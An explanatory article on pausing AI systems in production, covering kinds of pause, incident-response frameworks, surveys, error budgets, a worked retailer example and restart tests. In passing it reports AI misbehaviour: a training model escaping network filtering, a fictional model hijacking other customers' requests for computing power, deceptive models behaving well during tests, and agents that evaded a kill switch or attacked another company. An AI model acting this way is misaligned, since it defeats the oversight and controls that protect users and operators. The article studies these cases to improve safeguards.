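# Pausing AI systems in use to reassess their risks: is it workable?

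## What does it mean to pause an AI system in production?

A production pause is a temporary halt, full or partial, of an AI system in production while the organisation that runs it reassesses its risks. A system is "in production" once it does real work for users, whether customers or the developer's own staff, rather than running in a test environment. The event or measurement that starts the pause is called the trigger. The pause ends when the system meets the restart test, which is the condition for going back into service.

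People use the word "pause" more loosely in public debate. In 2023 it usually meant an industry-wide halt to training new models. The 2026 pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, mostly affected the training or release of new models, while their existing products kept running.

### From training to public use

The first big step in building a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is pretraining. A cluster of specialised chips processes an enormous amount of text and adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts the text well. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts.

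A training pause interrupts either step or delays its start. Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next Claude model from November 2026 to January, according to Gangwar (2026) in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. OpenAI interrupted training in September, after a model in training had used a gap in network filtering to query an outside chatbot. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference (running its models inside the company) on 1 October, after eleven days, according to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026).

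Neither halt affected the products customers use. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published that October, explains that the company's research settings differ from those in which customers use released models, partly because a model in development may not have finished its safety training. A failure in training is therefore evidence about the next product, and only indirectly about the current one.

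When training ends, testers probe the new model for dangerous capabilities and flaws. The developer's own staff may also start using it to write code or design experiments, which puts the model in production even though no outsider has used it. Anthropic is trying out a waiting period, a fixed delay between finishing a model and using it for a given purpose. If a model advances the state of the art, the company's researchers will not use it for work meant to make the next generation more capable until fourteen days after training ends. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that security and safety researchers may use the model during this period, once the company has confirmed that it is safe for internal use. The delay gives people time to study the new model before using it to build its successor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislators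 to require a delay of about 60 to 90 days for models that bring a large jump in capability, and to let a regulator extend it.

Unlike a waiting period, which ends after a set time, a release hold lasts until the finished model, or the safeguards around it, meet some condition. Anthropic announced one on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Staff can still use a model under a release hold, so the hold does not address risks that arise inside the company.

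After release, people reach the model through the developer's own app or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests. Only then can a developer pause something the public relies on, and the pause can be partial. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists the options for a model already in use: bar particular users, cap the number of requests, disable capabilities, forbid certain applications, or shut the model down. A feature suspension switches off one function while the rest keep working. A rollback restores an earlier version while engineers examine the newer one. A full shutdown removes all access for a time. A permanent withdrawal removes it for good and has no restart test, so it is not a pause, although a pause can turn into a withdrawal.

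| Kind of stop | Where it falls | What people can still use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pause | Before or during training | Every released model | OpenAI's eleven-day stop, which ended on 1 October 2026 (Exame) |
| Waiting period | Between the end of training and a given use | Released models, and the new one for other permitted uses | Anthropic's fourteen days before a new model may help improve the next (Mynavi News) |
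| Release hold | Between testing and public use | Released models; staff may also use the new one | Anthropic's pause on general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco) |
| Feature suspension | Production | The rest of the system | A developer turns off a chatbot's web browsing and leaves the chat running (invented) |
| Rollback | Production | An earlier version | A bank restores last month's customer assistant while engineers study errors in the new one (invented) |
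| Full shutdown | Production | Nothing until restart | A developer cuts all access after attackers defeat its filters, repairs them, then restores service (a scenario from O'Brien and colleagues) |
| Permanent withdrawal | End of production | Nothing | Meta took down Galactica, a language model for science, after three days in 2022 |

One event can fall into more than one row. OpenAI's September stop covered internal inference as well as training, so it was also an eleven-day production pause inside the company, to the extent that staff relied on those models for daily work.

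### Where the proposal comes from

The case for being ready to halt an AI system after release borrows from computer security, where organisations plan in advance how to respond to a break-in. O'Brien, Ee and Williams, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, applied this practice of incident response to frontier models, those at or near the most capable level of their time. They argue that testing before release can miss dangers. The tools for assessing models are immature, and a general-purpose model has too many possible uses to test them all. Some dangers appear only outside the laboratory, when the model interacts with other software or criminals find new ways to misuse it. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until it is over.

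The argument also covers models that were acceptable at release and became dangerous later. Users find better ways to prompt a model, connect it to tools, or wrap it in software that lets it pursue a task over many steps. O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional company that raises the number of requests customers may send each hour. The change makes autonomous agents built on the model practical for the first time, and soon somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company had not retrained the model, so even a careful review at launch could have missed the danger. The company then partly reverses the change, restoring the old cap for everyone except customers it had cleared beforehand, such as emergency services. It lifts the cap months later, when new controls are in place.

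A developer can pause a model only if it controls access to it. O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposal to models that the developer keeps behind an interface it controls. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can run a copy, and the developer has no practical way to restrict it.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society. The survey ran from 26 April to 8 May 2023, and 51 of the 92 people invited replied. They rated fifty statements about what companies should do if they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. On the statement that such companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities, 47 of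 the 51 (92.2%) agreed, 38 of them strongly, and two disagreed. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), company employees agreed less strongly on average, with a mean of 1.36 against 1.91 among both academics and civil society. The difference was not statistically significant, with 25 company respondents and about a dozen in each of the other groups.

That statement describes a training pause. Another item, that companies should have and practise an emergency response plan, comes closer to a production pause because the plan might include switching systems off, overriding their outputs or restricting access. Forty-nine of the 51 agreed with it (96.1%). At the time, Schuett and colleagues could find no public information on whether any of the companies had such a plan.

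The percentages probably overstate support for the proposal. Respondents did not have to specify how dangerous is "sufficiently" dangerous, who decides, or what ends the pause, and Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract wording raised agreement. They had also picked the invitees by hand and thought the list leaned towards people they already knew. Two later reviewers, in *Unjournal evaluation of towards best practices in AGI safety*, rated the survey highly but raised the same concerns about sampling and the gap between agreeing in the abstract and acting. The survey is good evidence that specialists accepted the principle in 2023, but it does not show whether a company would stop a product that was earning money.

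### The 2023 open letter and Manheim's objection

A much more public argument about pausing had begun a few weeks before the survey, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. The letter collected more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 the week before. They wanted the halt to be public, verifiable and common to all the key developers, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit compliance.

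The Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter did not ask companies to pause products already in use. Nine days later, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that its proposal did not imply a halt to all AI research, or to "the use of systems that have already been placed in the market". A company could have complied fully and kept GPT-4 running for every customer. The signatories were worried about models that did not yet exist, whereas a production pause applies to a system that people are using now.

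David Manheim, a policy researcher, made the most useful objection later in 2023, in an online debate about pausing AI. He thought some models should be illegal to build and wanted an international body with power to refuse them. But he could not support any concrete proposal for a pause, temporary or permanent, because none had clear criteria, the backing of the actors whose cooperation it needed, or a reasonable way to monitor compliance, let alone enforce it. He allowed that a voluntary six-month halt might send a valuable signal, unless companies carried on as before and merely released their models a little later. He thought a halt by one company or one country would give an advantage to the least responsible developers. He also took it as widely agreed that nobody would withdraw the systems already on the market, so neither the campaign nor its critic proposed pausing AI in production.

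Manheim's three complaints don't all apply equally to a company that pauses its own product. Monitoring is much easier because the company holds the logs and controls the system, though outsiders may still have to take its word. Backing is still a problem, but instead of a treaty among rivals, the company needs its managers and customers to tolerate the interruption. The lack of criteria is as serious as before. Without criteria for pausing, a company can argue during every incident that this one is not bad enough, and without criteria for restarting, it can resume whenever the pause starts to hurt the business.

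Later proposals for halting development have tried to supply the missing end condition. *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, by the campaign group PauseAI, rejects the six-month term and asks for an indefinite halt, until there is broad agreement that developers know how to build frontier AI safely. A 2025 statement from the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Neither proposal specifies a measurement that would settle whether its condition has been met.

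No industry-wide halt followed the 2023 letter. By 2026, heads of AI companies were arguing about the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that developers must improve their models more slowly, but in November he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes that passage, disagrees with it, and argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate. This dispute is about how fast new capabilities should arrive, and someone could take either side and still want a company to be able to switch off a product that is doing damage.

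### Four tests of a workable pause

A production pause is workable if it passes four tests. The first is whether the organisation can start it in time. People or software must notice the problem and decide to pause, and the pause must take effect, before most of the harm is done. Because automated systems can fail quickly, O'Brien and colleagues suggest triggering some restrictions automatically, with manual controls for cases that monitoring misses or that call for deliberation.

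Pauses also differ in whether they stop exposure to harm. A training pause cannot protect people who use an existing model, though it may protect later users. A rollback fails if the older version has the same flaw, which is why O'Brien and colleagues also allow for withdrawing previous versions. Suspending one feature helps only if the harm came through that feature.

The review then has to find or change something that continued use would not have. Engineers can investigate a fault while a system runs, and often do. Pausing helps when it frees staff to investigate, allows tests that would be unsafe on a live service, or lets engineers fix the fault before it affects more people. If the same system comes back with nothing learned, the pause has only delayed the harm, though the people it spared in the meantime still count in its favour under the second test.

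The last question is whether the organisation can withstand the disruption without abandoning the pause or having users evade it. Shutting a model down can break the products that other firms have built on it and send their customers to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries it could lead to deaths. They point out that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta pulled Galactica within three days, before much else depended on either. They worry that companies will be less willing to do the same with a model that many other businesses depend on.

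## How would a pause be run, from trigger to restart?

In a hypothetical example, an online retailer's customers talk to an AI agent. The agent runs on a language model the retailer rents from an AI developer through an API. The retailer has given it access to order records and the payment system, so it can trace parcels, answer questions about returns and issue refunds without a person's approval. It issues about 1,000 refunds a day, worth £50 on average. The retailer's policy is to refund a missing parcel only when the courier confirms the loss. One Monday the agent starts refunding anyone who claims a parcel never came, and 8% of its refunds are now wrong.

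O'Brien and colleagues divide the response to such a failure into four stages, adapted from a guide to computer-security incidents by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The company first prepares, then monitors the system and analyses alerts, then carries out the restriction, and finally restores the service and learns from the episode. The trigger and the decision to pause come between the second and third stages, and the restart test is part of the fourth.

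### Preparation

The company begins by listing the harms the system could cause, the specific weakness behind each, the threshold for acting and the response. In O'Brien and colleagues' example, the harm is help with biological weapons. If evidence appears that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, the company calls an emergency meeting. It keeps the model available only to safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to the previous generation until engineers close the gap or remove the capability. For the retailer, the harm is money paid out against policy, the threshold might be 0.5% of refunds, and the response is to cut the agent off from the payment system and send claims to staff.

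The retailer will find little help in choosing that 0.5%. The playbook for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework has recommendations for organisations that intend to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or results do not fit its intended use. That wording covers most of the options from rollback to shutdown. Where no established guidelines exist, though, NIST tells organisations to define their own "reasonable" risk tolerances. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using those tolerances to decide when to shut a model down, but said in 2023 that work on this had barely begun.

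AI developers have also set some thresholds of their own. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares developers' policies, which set conditions for halting development and deployment when the developer's safeguards cannot manage the risks. Those conditions concern severe risks from a model's capabilities and would not cover an agent that hands out refunds.

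Preparation also means deciding what customers will use while the system is off. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree this in advance with the businesses that depend on them, especially where an interruption could hurt people. The substitute might be an older model, ordinary software or human operators, and some customers might keep their access. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to set out these arrangements and allow the developer to restrict the service. Contracts that guarantee a minimum running time need an exception for emergencies, because otherwise the developer has a reason to bring a dangerous model back early. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that for some uses, such as deciding whether to launch a nuclear weapon, keeping AI out may be wiser than relying on a backup.

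While the agent's refunds are paused, the retailer's staff have to process claims by hand. At five minutes a claim, 1,000 refunds a day take about 83 hours of work, or eleven people on full shifts. If the retailer let its refund staff go when it installed the agent, claims will pile up. It could find this out before a failure by turning off the agent's refunds for an afternoon.

### Monitoring and the trigger

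O'Brien and colleagues list several ways to monitor a model in use. The developer can repeat its safety tests on each updated version, scan requests and answers for dangerous material, and look for unusual activity inside the model while it runs. It can also collect reports from outside researchers, users, journalists and incident databases. Whoever receives an alert then has to decide whether it reflects a real incident, harmless activity such as an authorised security test, or a mistake. For example, the retailer might see refunds jump after a courier strike even though every refund was correct.

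If the threshold is too low, staff get so many false alarms that they stop treating alerts as emergencies, or a useful system is taken offline needlessly. If it is too high, the harm continues. O'Brien and colleagues recommend grading both the alerts and the responses, so that a mild measure such as filtering outputs needs little evidence and a shutdown needs a lot.

One of O'Brien and colleagues' fictional cases shows how badly a sensible-looking threshold can perform. A model breaks into other customers' requests and replaces them with its own to get more computing power for a task. Between one and two in the morning, about 15% of answers have nothing to do with the question. Only about a tenth of those reach a person who could mark them unsatisfactory, because the rest go to software. Users can therefore mark at most about 1.5% of all answers, which is below the company's automatic cut-off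 of 3%. The cut-off works only in the next hour, when the true failure rate reaches about 30%. O'Brien and colleagues do not point this out, but it follows from their figures. The retailer's problem is worse, because customers who receive money they were not owed have no reason to complain.

Better monitoring costs money. OpenAI's current system for its research operation uses detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text), then passes suspicious cases to slower, more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors. A retailer could manage with something simpler, such as matching every refund against the courier's records overnight or having staff check a random sample.

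### Error budgets

Software companies already have a pause rule with a numerical trigger and a numerical end. The engineers responsible for a service give it a reliability target, called a service level objective, such as working 99.9% of the time. The error budget is the amount of failure that the target allows:

error budget = 100% − reliability target

A 99.9% target leaves an error budget of 0.1%. Four weeks contain 40,320 minutes (28 × 24 × 60), so the service may fail for 40.3 minutes over that period. Selleo's *Error budget explained*, a software vendor's guide, gives about 43 minutes for the same target because it calculates the budget over a month.

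Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, if a service has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases until the service is back within its target. Security fixes and faults of the highest priority (P0) are exempt. Google states that halting change is undesirable and that the halt is not a punishment. It gives the team permission to work on reliability when data show that reliability matters more than new features.

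Suppose the retailer's website fails for 25 minutes on 3 March and for 20 minutes on 10 March. The 45-minute total is over budget, so the freeze starts on 10 March. On 31 March the first failure drops out of the four-week window, the total falls to 20 minutes, and releases can resume. Google Cloud (2018) advises waiting until about a fifth of the budget is free again, roughly eight minutes here, so that a small fault does not immediately start another freeze. It also concedes that the rule can be too harsh, because one outage that uses up the whole month's budget in a day would block releases for a month. If that is unacceptable, it recommends at least slowing releases drastically.

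Manheim complained in 2023 that no proposal for pausing AI had clear criteria. An error budget does, and the team agrees on them before anyone has an interest in a particular answer. But exceeding the budget freezes only new versions, while the service keeps running. If the retailer copied the rule exactly, it would stop updating its agent but let it keep paying refunds. It would have to keep the same calculation but switch off refunds when the budget is exceeded.

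The freeze also ends when enough time has passed, whether or not anyone has found the cause. In a scenario from Google Cloud, a service suffers a 50% outage for an hour and nobody can explain it. After a week of investigation, the engineers pause feature releases until the outage passes out of the 30-day window, and more staff join the search in the meantime. Resuming releases without knowing the cause is a reasonable risk after an hour's outage, but a much worse one after a model has deceived its users.

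Harmful behaviour is also harder to count than downtime. Monitoring software can detect whether a server answered, but it would record a wrong refund as a success, because the agent replied promptly and the payment went through. Somebody has to compare the refund with the policy and the courier's records. With medical or legal advice, two competent reviewers may not agree on whether the answer was wrong.

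Allowing 0.5% of 28,000 refunds to be wrong gives the retailer a four-week budget of 140 errors. At Monday's rate of 80 a day, the agent exceeds it on the second day. If staff check 50 random refunds each day, they have a 98% chance of catching at least one of Monday's errors that day. Smaller faults are much harder to detect this way. At an error rate of 1%, twice the limit, the same checks would find nothing wrong on about six days in ten.

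Minutes of downtime are roughly interchangeable, but harms differ enormously in size. The retailer can partly correct for this by setting its budget in pounds instead of number of refunds. A monthly allowance of pathogen designs would be unacceptable, so a single confirmed case of a harm like that has to trigger the pause. Other harms build up without any single event that an engineer could log. O'Brien and colleagues put social and systemic effects in this group, and they are unsure that restricting a model would even help. Unlike a broken server, an attacker can also avoid detection by spreading actions over weeks so that no single one raises an alert.

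### Who may stop the system

O'Brien and colleagues describe the main ways to divide up the authority to stop a model, but leave the choice to each company. To show why automatic triggers are needed, they cite Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. The retailer is losing about £170 an hour, so it has time for somebody to look into the problem before stopping the model.

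An organisation can also give many people the authority to order a pause. On Toyota's production line, any worker can halt production by pulling the Andon cord. Amazon adopted the idea in customer service, where support staff can flag a product or pull it from distribution after reports of defects. This approach suits measures that cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. The retailer could let any shift supervisor turn off automatic refunds, since a needless stop would take up a few hours of staff time, but let only the head of operations shut down the whole agent.

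OpenAI has adopted a rule for pausing its research operation. When the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule covers training, testing and other research work, but not the products that the public uses. It is useful because it makes an ambiguous alert a reason to stop, when people would normally carry on for fear of halting important work for nothing. A half-hour limit would cost the retailer under £100 in wrong refunds, so it could afford one even if most alerts turned out to be real.

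Someone on duty at night also needs the authority to order a shutdown. In the case of the model that hijacks other customers' requests, the chief executive and the head of security are asleep when the security team concludes that a hack has occurred. The team leader checks the written plan, decides that the risk and the unknown cause justify an emergency shutdown, and orders it. If the plan had authorized only senior people, the model would have kept running until morning.

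The people with authority to pause a system may still decide not to. O'Brien and colleagues say a pause could drive customers to competitors, damage the company's reputation, and lead to legal claims if its contracts do not allow for interruptions. They expect some companies to avoid pauses by setting the threshold too high or never building the means to restrict a model properly. They propose automatic responses where the threshold is clear, public commitments, and penalties for ignoring the plan.

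More than one organisation may be able to pause the system. The retailer can disconnect its own agent, but only the developer can restrict the model for every business that uses it. The cloud company that hosts the model could also cut it off, and regulators may have legal powers to intervene. If the developer's model caused Monday's fault, other shops are probably losing money too, so the retailer should report the problem to the developer without waiting to understand it fully.

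### Could firms do it quickly?

The best recent evidence on how quickly organisations can halt AI systems comes from ISACA, a professional association for IT audit, security and related work. It surveyed more than 3,400 people in audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). According to ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape*, 56% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 32% believed it could do so within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer. The results for Europe were similar. Of 681 European respondents, 59% did not know and 21% said they could stop a system within half an hour (SecurityBrief UK, *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds*, 2026).

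In an ISACA survey, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. According to ISACA's preview of the results, 43% had high confidence that their organisation could investigate a serious AI incident and explain it to its leaders or regulators, while 27% had little or none. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Cybersecurity Staff Don’t Know How Fast They Could Stop a Cyber-Attack* attributes part of the problem to confusion about who is responsible for managing a company's AI applications.

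These figures need some discounting. ISACA, which ran the poll, certifies people for this kind of work, so it has a reason to publicise gaps. The respondents are individuals, and an auditor who doesn't know how fast a system could be stopped may work with an engineer who does. The question was also about security incidents, and a retailer might act faster on a visible loss of money.

The 32%, on the other hand, may be overconfident, since they reported a belief and not the result of a drill. Stop mechanisms can fail in use. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI, cited a recent incident in which a "kill switch" did not stop a rogue agent. Only the 12% in the poll who test their process have much reason for confidence.

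### Carrying out the pause

O'Brien and colleagues separate containment, which limits the spread of the harm, from remediation, which removes the cause. Containment comes first and can start before anyone knows the cause. By Monday afternoon the retailer's checkers have seen several refunds without a courier's confirmation, and the supervisor can turn refunds off without knowing why. In a deliberate attack, though, security teams sometimes delay containment to avoid alerting the intruder while they learn who it is and how to keep them out.

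The framework offers many partial measures beyond those already described. A developer can reduce the amount of text the model takes into account, reset conversations after a set number of exchanges, stop customers from retraining the model, or replace it with one that does a single job. The most severe measures are to cut power to the servers, destroy the model, or forbid its return until an independent reviewer approves. The retailer has fewer options than the developer.

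| Measure | How the retailer would apply it | What it fails to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Only customers with a long purchase history get automatic refunds | Wrong refunds to those customers |
| Frequency limit | The agent may issue ten refunds an hour | Nearly one wrong refund an hour at Monday's error rate |
| Output filter | Separate software blocks any missing-parcel refund without the courier's confirmation | Faults of a different kind |
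| Tool limit | The agent loses access to payments and passes claims to staff | Wrong promises made in conversation |
| Rollback | The developer restores last week's version of the model | The fault itself, if the update did not cause it |
| Full shutdown | The chat closes and customers use phone or email | Nothing further, but it also ends the harmless work |

The tool limit is the best first step here because it ends the losses at once, keeps parcel tracking available and doesn't require knowing the cause. A rollback may follow, but choosing it first would mean guessing what went wrong.

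The company then tells people, starting with those the interruption could hurt. O'Brien and colleagues recommend sorting customers into groups beforehand so that, for example, the makers of a mental-health app hear before individual subscribers. Containment cannot undo what has already happened, so it will not recover the money the retailer has paid or a pathogen design that a user has already circulated.

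### How long does a re-evaluation take?

On Tuesday the retailer's engineers replay Monday's conversations with the payment system disconnected, using both the current model and last week's. The current version, which the developer updated over the weekend, approves the unconfirmed claims that the older one refuses. O'Brien and colleagues warn that small updates can bring in new risks if the developer does not test them as it tests new models. The retailer decides to keep the new version and add the filter, so the model no longer makes the decision about courier confirmation.

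Next the retailer has to test whether the repair works and whether it has caused new problems, such as refusing customers who are owed money. The amount of testing depends on the retailer's limit for the error rate. If the true error rate were 0.5%, the chance of 600 correct decisions in a row would be about 5% (0.995 to the power of 600), so a run of 600 without an error gives reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.5%. With one error, the retailer would need about 950 cases for the same confidence. Reviewing 600 cases at five minutes each takes 50 hours, or a day and a half for five reviewers. The replayed conversations also have to resemble those after the restart, and they may not. If word has spread that the agent pays on request, more people will try to get money from it, and they will try harder.

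The same arithmetic makes it impractical to rule out rare catastrophes by sampling. Showing that a failure happens less than once in a million uses would take about three million trials without a failure, and somebody would have to be able to judge each one. For such risks, the reviewers need to argue why the failure cannot easily occur, and they may have to invent the tests first.

There is little data on how long real pauses last. In the fictional overnight case, the security team needs until five in the morning to conclude that a hack has occurred. Technical tests after the shutdown then show that the model itself was responsible, but O'Brien and colleagues do not say how long those tests take. OpenAI's halts to training in August and September 2026 lasted two weeks and eleven days, though some research work stayed paused for longer. One of these cases is invented and the others concern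 training at a single company, so they give only a rough idea of how long a product would need to be paused. The retailer could plausibly finish by Thursday. A developer that suspects its model of deceiving people should plan for weeks at least, and may never reach an answer that justifies restarting.

### The restart test

O'Brien and colleagues call for an extremely high bar before a company brings back a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure. They want outside auditors and testers to take part, and the company to retire the model if no adequate repair exists. They leave what the bar should require as an open research question. The most developed answer since then is the safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

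*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) treats deployment as a matter of degree, which includes releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain tasks. The retailer can therefore argue for restarting one use at a time. Refunds that staff approve need a weaker argument than refunds that nobody sees. In each safety case, the retailer has to show only that the system does not pose an unacceptable risk, not that nothing will go wrong.

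In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The requirement would therefore apply to restarting a paused run as well as starting a new one. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

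*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 on the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI reviews a training run. The documentation covers how the company trains the model to behave as intended and how it confines and monitors the model. A colleague from another team then writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety argument and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is accountable for the safety case and the response to incidents, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument holds.

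OpenAI's most useful provision for a production pause covers what happens afterwards. If somebody finds a problem that might undermine the safety case, such as a new security hole, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all the affected training. A priority alert that nobody acknowledges in time also pauses the run automatically. The safety case is used to decide both when to restart and when to pause again. The retailer's safety case depends on the filter and on accurate data from the courier. If the courier changes the format of its records, the argument fails and the retailer should pause refunds again before any customer gets the wrong amount.

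These OpenAI guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not the use of a model inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November OpenAI had put reviews between the later stages too. Under its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches the public. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. A developer could apply the same steps to a suspended product by moving it back a stage and making it pass the review again.

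Every veto in the September guidelines belongs to a senior manager of the company that wants the run to go ahead. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praised the guidelines but wanted the board and ordinary technical staff to hold vetoes too. thezvi also wanted attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even when a safeguard blocks it, and doubted that the complete list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The point about attempts applies to the retailer. If the filter blocks thirty forbidden refunds a day, the retailer loses no money, but the model is still attempting them and only the filter stops it. Blocked attempts are also easy to count, unlike wrong refunds that went through, so they make a good trigger for a pause.

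The restart can come in steps. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI reviewed its suspended research tasks one by one, resuming some under new controls and changing others first. The retailer might bring back refunds under £20 with staff approval, then without it, and raise the limit each week that the sample stays clean. If the error rate rises above 0.5% at any step, the retailer goes back one step instead of reconsidering the whole restart.

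### Follow-up

O'Brien and colleagues recommend reviewing every incident to find its root cause and why the original list of threats missed it. The retailer's list included wrong refunds but not the possibility that the model could change over a weekend without the retailer doing anything. The company shares what it learned with others that may have the same fault, in this case the developer and, through it, the other shops. Customers who lost service may be due credits or compensation, and O'Brien and colleagues want developers to settle those costs before launch so that the expense doesn't discourage a pause.

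For severe incidents, OpenAI's guidelines also call for researchers to rerun parts of the training with elements removed or altered to learn how the bad behaviour arose. Staff receive regular updates during the investigation and can apply to see the original records. The company tells affected outsiders as soon as possible, and publishes its findings and the changes it has made when the investigation ends. To make this possible, OpenAI stores the records of what its agents did in a form that nobody can edit.

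The retailer needs a smaller version of the same thing. It keeps Monday's conversations as a permanent test, asks the developer for notice before each model update, and runs the test on every new version before giving it access to the payment system. It also has to decide whether to ask customers who claimed in good faith to return the money.

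## When is a pause worth what it costs?

The retailer's decision on Monday was easy. Its agent was paying out about £4,000 a day in wrong refunds, while processing claims by hand costs roughly £1,250 a day at an assumed wage of £15 an hour. Switching off automatic refunds therefore saves money even if the engineers learn nothing during the pause. Most decisions are harder because nobody is yet sure that the fault exists or that a review would find it.

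### A rule for deciding

The rule that follows is an illustration made for this reference, not a published result. It compares pausing a system for a fixed number of days with leaving it running, using eight quantities:

- p is the chance that the system has a serious fault.
- h is the harm the fault does on each day of use, if it exists.
- b is the benefit the system brings on each day of use.
- T is the length of the pause in days.
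- L is the number of days of use after the pause.
- C is the cost of restarting, such as retesting and credits to customers.
- q is the chance that the review finds and fixes the fault, if it exists.
- r is the chance that continued use would have exposed the fault and led to a fix by day T.

If the company leaves the system running, it gets the benefit for all T + L days. A fault does harm for the first T days, and for the remaining L days unless somebody has fixed it by then:

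value of continuing = b × (T + L) − p × h × (T + (1 − r) × L)

If the company pauses, it gives up T days of benefit and pays the restart cost. The fault then does harm only after the restart, and only if the review missed it:

value of pausing = b × L − C − p × h × (1 − q) × L

Subtracting the first from the second shows that pausing wins when

p × h × (T + (q − r) × L) > b × T + C

The left side is the harm the company can expect to avoid, and the right side is what the pause costs.

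A service larger than the retailer's might be worth £100,000 a day and have a possible fault that would do £1 million of harm a day. Staff put the chance of the fault at 10%. The pause would last 14 days, with 180 days of use afterwards, and restarting would cost £200,000. The review has a 50% chance of success, and continued use would reveal nothing about the fault. The pause then avoids £10.4 million of expected harm (0.1 × 1,000,000 × (14 + 0.5 × 180)) and costs £1.6 million.

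The margin is large because a 10% chance of losing £1 million a day cancels the £100,000 benefit exactly. Each day off costs nothing on balance, so the review only has to earn back the £200,000 restart cost, and a q of about 1% would do that. The result changes quickly as the fault becomes less likely:

| Chance of a serious fault (p) | How far q must exceed r for the 14-day pause to pay |
|---|---|
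| 10% | About 1 percentage point |
| 5% | 10 points |
| 2% | 37 points |
| 1% | 81 points |
| 0.5% | Impossible, even if the review is certain to succeed |

Even at 10%, the pause is not worth its £1.6 million cost if r equals q, because the harm avoided falls to £1.4 million. Engineers can often study a fault while the system runs, so a company that assumes r is zero will overestimate the benefit of pausing.

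Setting L at 180 assumes that a fault missed in the first fortnight keeps doing £1 million of damage a day for six months. That is plausible if the harm is scattered or slow to appear, but not if customers would complain within a week. If L is 20 days, the pause is still worthwhile at a 10% chance of a fault (£2.4 million against £1.6 million), but at 1% no review could justify it.

The rule slightly favours pausing in one respect, because it counts all 14 days of harm against continued use even if somebody would have fixed the fault on the third day. It also leaves out one advantage of pausing, which is that the company can withdraw the system instead of restarting it if the review finds a fault that nobody can repair. The benefit b should include what users lose during a pause, and C should include the loss of customers who leave for a competitor and never return.

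### False alarms

A pause usually starts with an alarm, which changes p but seldom settles it. Suppose one in a hundred comparable systems has a serious fault, and the alarm goes off for 90% of faulty systems and 10% of sound ones. Among 1,000 systems, it goes off for 9 of the 10 faulty ones and 99 of the 990 sound ones. The chance that a system that sets off the alarm is faulty is therefore 9 in 108, or 8.3%.

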